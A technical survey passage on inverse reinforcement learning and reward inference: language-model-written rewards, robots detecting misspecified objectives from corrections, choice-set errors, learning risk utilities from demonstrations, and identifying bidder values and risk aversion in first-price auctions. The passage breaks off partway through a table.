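The new BabyAI levels were a weak check on prior knowledge. In two of them, even agents trained on the real reward almost always failed. In OpenMatchingDoor, agents trained on the real reward succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained on GRACE's reward. This could mean that the language model does worse on unfamiliar tasks, or only that its reward function gave the agent too little guidance.

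The MuJoCo results are better evidence that GRACE can learn from data, because the states are lists of unlabelled numbers and there is no instruction. The language model wrote small programs to compare the averages and spreads of each number in expert and other behaviour, and based its rewards on the differences. A similar test in BabyAI could replace the words in the instructions and the codes for objects with arbitrary symbols.

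### Whether the real reward was recovered

Perfectly separating expert states from negative states does not identify the reward, because any function that ranks the states in the same order separates them equally well. Agents trained on two such functions can behave differently.

One of the BabyAI reward functions that Sapora and colleagues print gives 100 when the agent faces the target, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to it. An agent standing next to the target but facing away gets 0.5 per step. Turning to face the target gives 100 and ends the episode. With the discount factor of 0.999 that they used in training, waiting one step first returns 0.5 + 0.999 × 100 = 100.4. The best policy under this function is therefore to wait beside the target until just before time runs out. The real reward is higher for finishing at once, but both policies count as successes, so the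 success rate doesn't distinguish them. Potential-based shaping would have avoided this problem by rewarding progress towards the target instead of proximity to it.

The separation can also be perfect when the reward function omits part of the goal. In OpenTwoDoors, GRACE often produced a reward function that ignored the required order of opening the doors. In SortColors, it sometimes produced one that rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Random behaviour rarely includes opening both doors in the wrong order, so the data did not contradict these functions.

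Sapora and colleagues point out that a single relevant negative example can correct such an error, but somebody has to notice what is missing, perhaps by reading the code, before they can provide one. They also suggest treating everything a newly trained agent does as a negative example, which would catch an agent that opened the doors in the wrong order. But once the agent has learned the task properly, this would label correct behaviour as negative too.

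## A robot whose candidate objectives all miss what the person wants

The learners described so far return a reward whether or not their candidate class contains a good one. A robot that learns this way from a person's corrections can change its behaviour in ways the person never asked for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a woman standing beside it. She pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push also happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

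The error comes from a standard learning rule. The robot plans the path with the lowest cost θ·Φ, where Φ lists its features, added up along the path, and θ lists their weights. When a push bends the path, the robot sets

θ_new = θ − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

where α controls the speed of learning. If the push reduces the total distance to the table, the weight on that distance rises, and the robot moves lower from then on. The rule treats every change in a known feature as something the person intended.

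### Why a probability for each candidate does not help

A more cautious robot could keep a probability for each candidate objective instead of a single best guess. Suppose it starts with three equally likely candidates: stay close to the table, keep the cup upright, and move efficiently. The woman's push had a probability of 4 in a million under the first candidate and 1 in a million under each of the other two. Bayes' rule divides each number by their total, so the robot now gives "stay close to the table" a probability of 67% and the other two 17% each. Three such pushes bring the first candidate to 97%.

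The result would be the same if the probabilities of the push had been 40%, 10% and 10%. The posterior probabilities have to add up to one, so the robot divides by the total, which discards the fact that every candidate made the push extremely unlikely. The robot could add "none of these" as a fourth candidate, but then it would need to know how likely the push would be if none of the others were right.

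### Estimating confidence

This work usually models behaviour with the Boltzmann model again, treating costs as negative values. Researchers normally fix its reliability parameter β in advance. But when the observer used the wrong formula for the commuter who had to arrive by nine, the error made her choices look random, which means a low β. Bobu and colleagues test for this kind of error by having the robot estimate β together with the weights. A low estimate for every candidate objective suggests that none of them captures what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper, calls the estimate *situational confidence*.

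For full demonstrations, the robot can do this calculation almost directly. In the 2020 paper, it considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sample paths. Suppose that, under every set of weights, a demonstration's cost is at least one unit higher than the best path's. If β is 10, the demonstration's probability is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. If β is close to zero, all the paths are about equally likely, so the probability is about 1 in 1,500. The low β therefore fits the demonstration better. Because a low β makes the demonstration about equally likely under all the weights, the robot's beliefs about the weights hardly change.

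(All the sets of weights must have the same overall size, because doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.)

This calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react to a push while it is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. The robot works out how much the push u changed its known features.
2. It finds u*, the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
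3. It estimates its confidence from the wasted effort: β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)), where k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push and λ is the cost of effort.
4. It converts β̂ into a probability p that its features can explain the push. For this it uses recorded pushes for which the researchers know what the person was trying to correct.
5. It multiplies the usual update by w = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀), where L₁ is the likelihood of the feature change if the person intended it and L₀ the likelihood if she did not.

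Suppose the woman pushes with a force of 6 newtons sideways and 1 newton down, and only the downward part affects the distance to the table. The weakest push with the same effect is 1 newton straight down. With k = 2 and λ = 1, the confidence is 2 / (2 × (37 − 1)) = 0.028. If values this low are nine times as common among recorded pushes that the robot could not explain as among those it could, and both kinds of push are equally likely beforehand, then p is 10%. If L₁ and L₀ are equal, w is also 10%. The robot then raises the weight on closeness to the table by 0.02, where an ordinary learner would raise it by 0.2.

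If she had pushed 6 newtons down and 1 newton sideways, the confidence would have been 2 / (2 × (37 − 36)) = 1, and the robot would have made most of the usual update.

The formula measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so it can give misleading confidence values for gentle pushes. A push of 0.6 newtons sideways and 0.1 newtons down has the same direction as the first push, but its confidence is 2.8, higher than for the hard push that was almost straight down. The effect of this error is limited because a gentle push also changes the features less.

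### The experiments with corrections

To test the estimate β̂, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during this stage. The researchers calculated afterwards what β̂ would have been if the robot had known various subsets of these features. It was significantly higher when the subset included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero otherwise. Pushes that the known features couldn't explain still changed those features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have drawn false conclusions from them.

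The researchers then tested the whole method with 12 participants who had never used the robot. In two tasks, the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's candidate objectives included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then corrected both a robot that used the ordinary rule and one that estimated its confidence.

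When the robot's candidate objectives lacked the relevant feature, estimating confidence brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one, as measured by the features (p = 0.001). When the objectives included the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated confidence (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in how well it completed or understood the task.

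The survey result makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. The method prevents the robot from learning something false, but doesn't teach it what the person wanted. The test was fairly easy, since the pushes used to calibrate the method involved the same arm and kinds of correction as in the test.

### The experiments with demonstrations

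For the 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop, while the arm held a cup of coffee. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

| Instruction to participants | Did the robot know the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
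| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear favourite, with very low confidence |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from another starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence, for some demonstrations, and very low confidence for others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 |

In the third case, some people demonstrated paths that avoided both their bodies and the laptop, so the robot had an explanation that fit those paths well but was wrong. Others demonstrated a short path that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was fairly low when it combined all 12 demonstrations. A mistaken explanation is therefore easier to detect when people demonstrate the task in different ways.

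In the fourth case, the robot had the right feature, but people did not optimise it as the formula required. The feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems a natural way to carry coffee. Their demonstrations looked noisy to the robot, although the people may have been moving the cup as they intended.

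### What low confidence cannot distinguish

Low confidence means that the person's input looks inefficient under every candidate. A missing feature can cause this, but so can a clumsy push by someone who cares only about the table. The behavioural model may also be wrong, for instance because people don't trade effort against results as it assumes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell an incomplete set of features from a wrong model of the person. Ignoring the push is reasonable whether the cause is clumsiness or a missing feature, but adding a feature would help only if one is missing.

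This work leaves open what happens when a person changes her mind. If she pushes the arm straight down on Monday and straight up on Tuesday, the method for corrections assigns high confidence to both pushes, because it evaluates each one separately. A robot that pooled two demonstrations that conflicted in this way would have low confidence in any fixed set of weights, and could mistake her change of mind for a missing feature.

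High confidence can also be misleading, as with the laptop. This problem gets worse as the candidate class grows, because a flexible class is more likely to contain some function that fits a single push. The wide classes described earlier, such as Gaussian processes, therefore make a missing feature harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit, and expect that only a larger and more varied set of inputs can reveal that no candidate explains everything.

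### Asking the person to teach the feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for help whenever its estimate of β falls below a threshold, which suggests that a feature is missing. It asks for *feature traces*, movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. The woman would hold the arm close to her body and move it away until she felt comfortable, then repeat the movement from other directions and heights.

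A neural network learns a function φ that gives each state a value between 0 and 1. Every earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than every later one, and the model allows for human error by assuming that

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace of 20 states yields 190 comparisons. Ten such traces yield 1,900, plus 90 that encourage equal values among the starting states and among the final states. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it couldn't explain to update that weight.

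A complete demonstration would also contain information about the missing feature, but mixed with information about everything else the person cares about. A network trained on demonstrations can fit them and still generalise badly to states far from them. In tests on a physical arm and in a user study in simulation, learning from feature traces required less data than deep inverse reinforcement learning and produced rewards that generalised better. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations, with the person teaching each feature separately before demonstrating the task. It reports that participants could teach good features and found the procedure intuitive.

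The researchers still had to help the robot by training its network on either positions or orientations, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them when it received both. The method also assumes that the woman knows what she was correcting. If she had stumbled against the arm, the robot would still ask her to teach it a feature.

### Letting a language model propose the feature

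The person may find it easier to say what is wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a method that starts from a spoken or typed correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the robot's current features cover the correction and, if they don't, proposes a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. Unlike the systems in the previous section that write whole reward functions, FLEX uses the language model only to choose and define the features.

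ALGAE, a 2024 method, can only add features. In small grid worlds where the robot needed only a new feature, FLEX and ALGAE both scored 1.00, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. Where the robot needed to broaden a feature, FLEX scored 0.91 and ALGAE 0.59. A language model that rewrote the whole feature list in one step scored 0.64 when the list needed just one addition. In a user study, 12 participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for understanding their intent (p = 0.006).

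These tests suit a language model well because the researchers gave participants common-sense preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, a lit candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from glass. The method is less reliable for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A language model would probably not guess that a commuter avoids a toll road because its bridge frightens her, unless she mentioned the bridge. Broadening can also go too far, since someone who worries only about her laptop may not want the robot to detour around every calculator. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might have better common sense, but it would still lack information about the particular person.

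A feature can also be on the robot's list while the demonstrations say almost nothing about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β, so that a path τ has a probability proportional to

exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

Here θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i and β_i is how much attention she paid to it while demonstrating. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on her behaviour, so the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, uses a language model to discard those that seem irrelevant to the task, and asks her about the rest, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop.

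In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations after such an explanation improved the learned reward by an average of 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after participants had watched the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, though statistically clear, and part of it may come from the extra weight the learner gave to the named feature. The explanation always named the right feature, so this part of the study did not test whether the robot could find it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up, uses the same kind of detection to direct people's attention when they compare two paths. Both methods assume the right feature is already among the candidates.

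### When the robot is wrong about the person's options

A robot can account for every relevant feature and still misread a person's choice because it is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

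The Boltzmann model compares a person's choice with everything else she could have done, so the robot has to assume which options she had. If she does something outside the assumed set, the error is obvious and the robot can switch to a safe default. Freedman and colleagues studied the harder case, in which her choice is in both her real set and the assumed one.

One study simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava, and measured how much reward the robot lost because it was wrong about which options the person could choose from. When the best option was available to the person, the average loss was close to zero. The study also proved that, for two sets of options, the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from both sets, and the robot is as likely to assume the first set when the person has the second as it is to assume the second when the person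 has the first.

The worst results came when the robot's set included a best option that the person didn't have, and she had other options that the set left out. Suppose she can demonstrate only two routes of 30 steps, one through 10 squares of lava and the other through 12, and she chooses the first. The robot leaves out the second route and assumes she could instead have taken 20 steps through 5 squares or 15 steps through none. Her choice is the longest route the robot considers and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that she likes lava and long routes, when she actually dislikes both. The average loss in this class was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included all of the person's options but the best one was unavailable to her. In the first class, a single trial with a loss of 24.7 accounted for half of the average, and the median loss was zero.

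Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, because a larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. They caution that they drew most of the option sets at random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and this alone caused a loss of 0.67.

Situational confidence might not detect this failure. If the robot's candidates include a liking for lava, one of them explains the demonstration very well, so the confidence is high. In the 2020 experiments with demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues did not allow negative weights, so the robot could not have inferred that someone wanted the cup near the laptop. With a similar restriction on lava, no candidate would have explained the long route well, and the robot would have reported low confidence.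 But to impose that restriction, the designer has to know in advance which things people want to avoid.

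## Recovering the curve of an agent's attitude to risk

An observer may know exactly what reward an agent gets for every step and still fail to predict its choices, because agents differ in how much risk they will accept. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent in an MDP with H steps, each of which gives a known reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

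E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where U is an unknown function that increases with the total reward. They call the problem of finding U *utility learning*.

If U is a straight line, the agent maximises its average total reward, as ordinary IRL assumes. If U is concave, the agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Such an agent is *risk-averse*, as a bidder in an auction may be. If U is convex, the agent prefers the gamble.

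The utility of a basket of fruit was *ordinal*, meaning only the ranking mattered, so U³ worked as well as U. Risky choices require a *cardinal* utility, in which the relative sizes of the gaps also matter. An agent with U(x) = x is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. An agent with U(x) = x³ gets 125 from the sure 5 and 500 on average from the gamble, so it gambles. The only changes to U that preserve every such choice are multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant. Lazzati and Metelli can therefore fix U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H without changing any of the agent's choices.

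### A sure 5 or an even chance of 10

Suppose that H is 10 and the agent takes a sure 5 over an even chance of 0 or 10. The observer learns only that

U(5) ≥ ½U(0) + ½U(10) = 5

so U(5) could be anything from 5 up to almost 10. The rest of the curve only has to increase. The agent may not even be risk-averse in general. If U(2) is 0.1 and U(5) is 9, it takes the sure 5 here, but it would give up a sure 2 for an even chance of 0 or 5.

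The observer can learn more by changing the odds, which creates a new environment each time. If the agent turns down a 60% chance of 10 but accepts a 70% chance, U(5) lies between 6 and 7. Offering 65% next would halve that range. Suppose the observer continues and finds that the agent is indifferent at 70%, so U(5) is 7. U(2) could still be anything between 0 and 7, and finding it requires a new set of choices, such as between a sure 2 and various chances of 5.

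Assuming that the agent is risk-averse everywhere would help, because a concave curve through 0, 7 and 10 must have U(2) between 2.8 and 5.2 and U(7) between 8.2 and 9.8. Joining the known points with straight lines gives the lowest possible curve, which is concave. The highest possible values may not all lie on one concave curve, as *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) shows for concave utilities in general. Here, U(2) can be 5.2 or U(7) can be 9.8, but not both, because the curve would then get steeper at 5.

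### Why the agent has to remember its winnings

In an ordinary MDP, an agent can always act optimally by looking only at its current state. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which most people would also consider what they had already earned. Someone must choose between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. The gamble is easier to accept for a person who already has €1,000 than for a person with nothing, who would find the sure €50 attractive.

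If the gamble pays out half the time and U is the square root of the agent's total in euros, an agent starting from nothing prefers the sure €50, with a utility of 7.07, to the gamble, with an expected utility of 6.12. The same agent starting from €1,000 prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 32.77, compared with 32.40 for the sure €50.

If the agent arrives with nothing on half of its visits and with €1,000 on the other half, an observer who records only the state sees it choose each option half the time. An ordinary IRL learner will infer that the two options are about equally good and attribute the variation to chance, although the agent has a clear preference each time. The observer of the commuter made the same mistake by ignoring her departure time.

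Adjusting the rewards is also the only way an ordinary IRL learner can explain caution. The agent with the square-root utility is indifferent between a sure 2.5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. A learner that doesn't know the rewards and assumes linearity will infer that receiving 2.5 is worth half as much as receiving 10. It will then predict that the agent prefers three certain payments of 2.5 to one certain payment of 10. This is wrong for any agent that prefers more to less, because the three payments total only 7.5. Lazzati and Metelli prove that when outcomes are certain, U has no effect on behaviour, because every increasing U favours the highest total.

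Forgetting can be costly for the agent itself. In an example they construct, utilities run from 0 to 4 and the agent reaches a choice with either 0 or 1 already collected. The best policy that ignores this difference has an expected utility of 2.6, and the best policy that uses it has about 3.0. (They state the difference as 0.5, but their own numbers give 0.4.)

Adding the running total of rewards to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. Lazzati and Metelli do this to compute the agent's best policy. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they round each reward to a grid. An IRL learner that doesn't know the rewards could not compute the total, so it would have to put the agent's entire history into the state instead.

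### When two curves that fit predict different choices

Each observed choice gives one inequality. If η(G) is the probability of ending with total G after the chosen action and η′(G) the probability after the rejected one, then

Σ_G U(G) × (η(G) − η′(G)) ≥ 0

A prediction about a new choice is safe if it follows from the inequalities already observed and the fact that U increases. For example, an agent that takes a sure 5 over an even chance of 10 will also take a sure 6 over a 40% chance of 10. If the prediction doesn't follow from these, some of the curves that fit will predict one choice and some the other.

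Lazzati and Metelli give an example with four possible totals. The agent chooses an action that leads to each total with a probability of 25%, and rejects one that leads to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. Both of these curves explain its choice:

| Total reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Second curve | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The chosen action has an expected utility of 0.505 under the first curve and 0.7475 under the second, while the rejected action has 0.015 and 0.5. Suppose the rejected action instead leads to 1 with 30% probability and to 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then 0.597 under both curves, so an agent with the first curve will switch to it, but an agent with the second won't. The original choice showed only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75), so it revealed little about how much the agent values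 0.75.

Changing the rewards instead of the probabilities can have the same effect. Even in the original environment, a machine that acts on the agent's behalf can do badly. In another of their examples, the agent takes a sure 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One curve that fits this choice gives the two options equal value, so a machine that learned it might choose the gamble. Under another curve that fits, the sure 0.5 is worth 1.099 and the gamble 0.099. A machine that only had to act in this environment could avoid the problem by copying the agent's actions instead of inferring a utility.

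### How much more environments can reveal

Lazzati and Metelli prove that U can be recovered exactly if the observer sees every deterministic optimal policy for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards. Seeing all the optimal policies reveals exactly when the agent is indifferent, and each point of indifference turns an inequality into an equation.

Their proof is a version of the procedure with the sure 5, but it needs an extra step. The gamble's two outcomes follow from the same first action, which pays the same reward whatever happens next. No gamble can therefore lead to the lowest possible total, 0, and the highest, H. The observer first has to find U(1) from three overlapping comparisons:

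- a sure 1.5 against a gamble between 1 and H
- a sure 1 against a gamble between 0.5 and 1.5
- a sure 0.5 against a gamble between 0 and 1

The three points of indifference give three equations in U(0.5), U(1) and U(1.5). Once U(1) is known, one more gamble is enough to find the utility of any other total.

Nobody could collect all this behaviour, and a finite number of choices usually leaves a range of possible values for each point on the curve, though that range can become very small. *Recovering utility* (2023) gives conditions under which the utilities that explain someone's choices between uncertain payments converge to the true one as the data grow. An observer who can choose the environments has a large advantage over one who has to wait for informative choices.

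Extra environments don't help in the same way if the behavioural model is wrong. Expected utility theory weights each outcome by its probability, but *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026) lists several rival models, including prospect theory, in which people distort the probabilities. Suppose a woman values money linearly but treats a 60% chance as if it were 50%. She is indifferent between a sure 5 and a 60% chance of 10, so the observer, assuming expected utility, will set U(5) to 6 and infer that she is risk-averse. *Nonparametric estimation of utility functions* (2018) discusses the argument that such departures from expected utility bias the estimated curve.

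Comparing several gambles could expose this error, because the answers might not fit any single curve. The same woman would be indifferent between a sure 2.5 and a 60% chance of 5, which puts U(2.5) at 60% of 6, or 3.6. If she judges a 25% chance correctly, she would also be indifferent between a sure 2.5 and a 25% chance of 10, which puts U(2.5) at 2.5 instead.

### Two algorithms

Real data also contain sampling error, so Lazzati and Metelli measure how badly a candidate curve fits instead of requiring an exact fit. The error in each environment is the suboptimality loss from inverse optimisation, which here is the expected utility the demonstrator gives up if the candidate curve is right. In the example with the sure 5, a curve with U(5) = 4 has an error of 1, and any curve with U(5) ≥ 5 has an error of zero.

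Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, accepts a candidate if its total error over N environments is below a tolerance. With enough data, it classifies all candidates correctly with high probability, except those whose error is within ε of the tolerance. To test many candidates at once, the number of demonstrations it needs in each environment grows roughly as

N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴

where L is the steepest slope that the curve may have. Halving ε therefore multiplies the requirement by 16. For a single candidate, the requirement grows only as N²H²/ε², so halving ε multiplies it by 4.

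The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a curve that fits. It repeats these steps:

1. It computes the best policy for its current curve.
2. It compares how often this policy and the demonstrator reach each total.
3. It raises the utility of totals that the demonstrator reaches more often, and lowers the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often.
4. It replaces the result with the closest curve that increases, has the right end points and is nowhere steeper than L.

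For example, if the current curve has U(5) = 4, the best policy is to gamble. But the demonstrator always ends with 5, so the algorithm raises U(5). At the end, it returns the average of the curves it has tried. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its total error is at most ε after a number of rounds that also grows as N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴.

A curve with a small error can still be far from the true one. The straight line U(x) = x explains the choice of a sure 5 perfectly, so the algorithm could return it even if the agent's real U(5) is 9. Both algorithms also need the rewards as input. Lazzati and Metelli leave learning the rewards and U together to future work. This is harder because someone who takes the sure 5 may dislike risk, or may like something else about that option.

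### What fifteen people said they would do

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and gave their choice for each state, step and amount already collected. Ten of the 15 made choices that depended on the amount collected.

This is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, but the sample was small, and asking about each amount separately may have suggested to participants that the amount should matter. The answers also don't show that people maximise a fixed U, because someone who gambles more freely with recent winnings than with savings would give answers that depend on the amount too. The other five participants may still have cared about risk, because some curved utilities don't require an agent to remember how much it has collected. If U(x) is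 proportional to 1 − exp(−cx), with c above zero, money already collected multiplies every remaining difference in utility by the same factor, so the agent is risk-averse but makes the same choice whether it has €0 or €1,000.

When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on the participants' answers, it converged fastest with very large adjustments in each round. They attribute this partly to the many curves that fit behaviour in a single environment. In simulations with several environments, much smaller adjustments could work best, because fewer curves fit and the algorithm had to be more precise. Adding environments also increased the number of rounds needed, while adding states or actions only made each round slower.

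### Learning from stated preferences

The size of a reward can also remain unknown when people compare examples of behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the usual assumption that a person compares two segments of behaviour by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in each segment. Under this assumption, any mistakes she makes follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

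Their counterexample is a choice between a safe action that returns 0 and a risky action that returns −10 half the time and a prize the other half. The risky action is better if the prize is 11, since it then averages 0.5, but worse if the prize is 9, since it then averages −0.5. A person who compares partial returns without making mistakes ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases. Her answers therefore reveal only an ordinal utility, which isn't enough to determine the better action because that depends on a cardinal utility.

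In principle, we could infer the size of the prize from her mistakes, as Skalse and colleagues also found. But under the formula, she would mistakenly prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. We would need tens of thousands of comparisons to distinguish the two prizes.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare segments by their *regret*, which is the sum over all steps of

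V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the best policy. Regret therefore measures how good the decisions were, regardless of luck.

| | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the risky action | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ranking by partial return | win, safe, lose | win, safe, lose |
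| Regret of the safe action | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regret of the risky action, win or lose | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ranking by regret | win and lose tied, then safe | safe, then win and lose tied |

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the set of optimal policies, whether or not the person makes mistakes, but don't necessarily identify the rewards. Without mistakes, a prize of 11 and a prize of 1,000 produce the same ranking. With mistakes, the learner can also infer how much better the risky action is on average, but not what a win and a loss are each worth. A prize of 11 with a loss of 10 can't be distinguished from a prize of 1 with a loss of 0. If the chance of winning then falls to 20%, the risky action is worth −5.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the learner could again recommend the wrong action.

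The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, and that they would rather see someone sensibly decline a lottery ticket than buy one and win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. The regret model predicted online workers' comparisons better than partial return did, and it led to policies that better matched people's preferences. But the task was a delivery game in which no move's result depended on chance, so the workers never had to judge a gamble.

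## What bids in a sealed-bid auction reveal about the bidders

In a *first-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. An observer who knows these rules and sees the bids may still not know what the object is worth to each bidder or how much risk she will accept. Lazzati and Metelli's observer knew every reward and had to find only the curve of the utility, while the auction observer has to find both the object's worth to each bidder and the curve of her utility. The auction observer has one advantage, because she can see the other bids that a bidder's chance of winning depends on.

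The standard model assumes *independent private values*. Each bidder knows her own value v, and the values are drawn independently from one distribution F. The model also assumes that the bidders are in equilibrium, so each bid is a best response to how the others bid.

### Working back from a bid to a value

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong published the basic method in 2000. Let I be the number of bidders, G(b) the probability that a given bid is below b, and g(b) the density of bids at b. A bid of b beats one rival with probability G(b) and all of them with probability G(b)^(I−1). A *risk-neutral* bidder cares only about her average gain, so she chooses b to maximise

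(v − b) × G(b)^(I−1)

Raising the bid by a tiny amount costs her that amount whenever she would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b)^(I−1). It also raises her chance of winning v − b, at a rate of (I−1)G(b)^(I−2)g(b). At the best bid, the cost and the benefit are equal, and rearranging gives

v = b + G(b) / ((I−1)g(b))

The observer can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the bids. She then computes a value for each bid and uses the distribution of these values as her estimate of F, without having to assume a formula for F.

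Suppose two companies bid for the timber on each of many tracts, and their bids are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 million euros. The distribution function is then G(b) = 2b and the density is g(b) = 2, so a company that bids b values the timber at v = b + G(b)/g(b) = 2b. A company that bid 0.3 million euros values the timber at 0.6 million, and values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 million.

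### How an unknown utility breaks the method

Now suppose that each bidder has a utility U of her gain, with U(0) = 0 for losing. She maximises U(v − b) × G(b)^(I−1), and the same steps give

λ(v − b) = G(b) / ((I−1)g(b)), where λ(x) = U(x)/U′(x)

If U is a straight line, λ(x) = x and the equation reduces to the earlier formula. Otherwise the equation has two unknowns, the bidder's value and the function λ, and each bid supplies only one number.

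If U(x) = x^0.5, then λ(x) = 2x, so the observer halves the gain she infers. For the same two-bidder auctions, she gets v = b + b/2 = 1.5b. She now infers that the company that bid 0.3 values the timber at 0.45, and that values are uniform on 0 to 0.75. This company is cautious enough to give up much of its profit for a better chance of winning, and it bids exactly as a risk-neutral company with higher values would.

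These are only two of the possibilities. For any a between 0 and 1, bidders with utility x^a and values uniform on 0 to (1 + a)/2 would bid the same way. Assuming a formula for the utility is therefore not enough to estimate the degree of risk aversion from the bids. To estimate it, Campo, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2011) also restricted one quantile of the distribution of values and used differences between the auctioned objects.

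*Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2009) also shows that the model with an unknown utility places only weak restrictions on the bids. An observer who allows extreme risk aversion can explain almost any smooth pattern of bids, but risk neutrality is easier to refute. Suppose that, with two bidders, half of all bids are below 0.30, where the density is 1, and 54% are below 0.32, where the density is 3. The risk-neutral formula gives values of 0.80 and 0.50, so the higher bid would come from the lower value, which can't happen in equilibrium. With utility x^a, the values are 0.30 + 0.50a and 0.32 + 0.18a, which are in the right order if a is below about 0.06, meaning the bidders are extremely risk averse.

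A seller considering a change of format needs to know which explanation is correct. In an *ascending auction*, the price rises until only one bidder remains, and each bidder stays in until the price reaches her value, whatever her attitude to risk. With two bidders, the average price is 0.333 if values are uniform on 0 to 1, but only 0.25 if they are uniform on 0 to 0.75. The first-price auction earns 0.333 on average in both cases. Switching to an ascending auction would therefore leave average revenue unchanged in the first case and reduce it by a quarter in the second.

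### Adding a third bidder

The observer can separate the two explanations if some tracts attract three bidders from the same populations. With utility x^a and values uniform from zero, the equilibrium bid is

b = v × (I−1) / (I−1+a)

| | Risk-neutral bidders | Bidders with utility x^0.5 |
|---|---|---|
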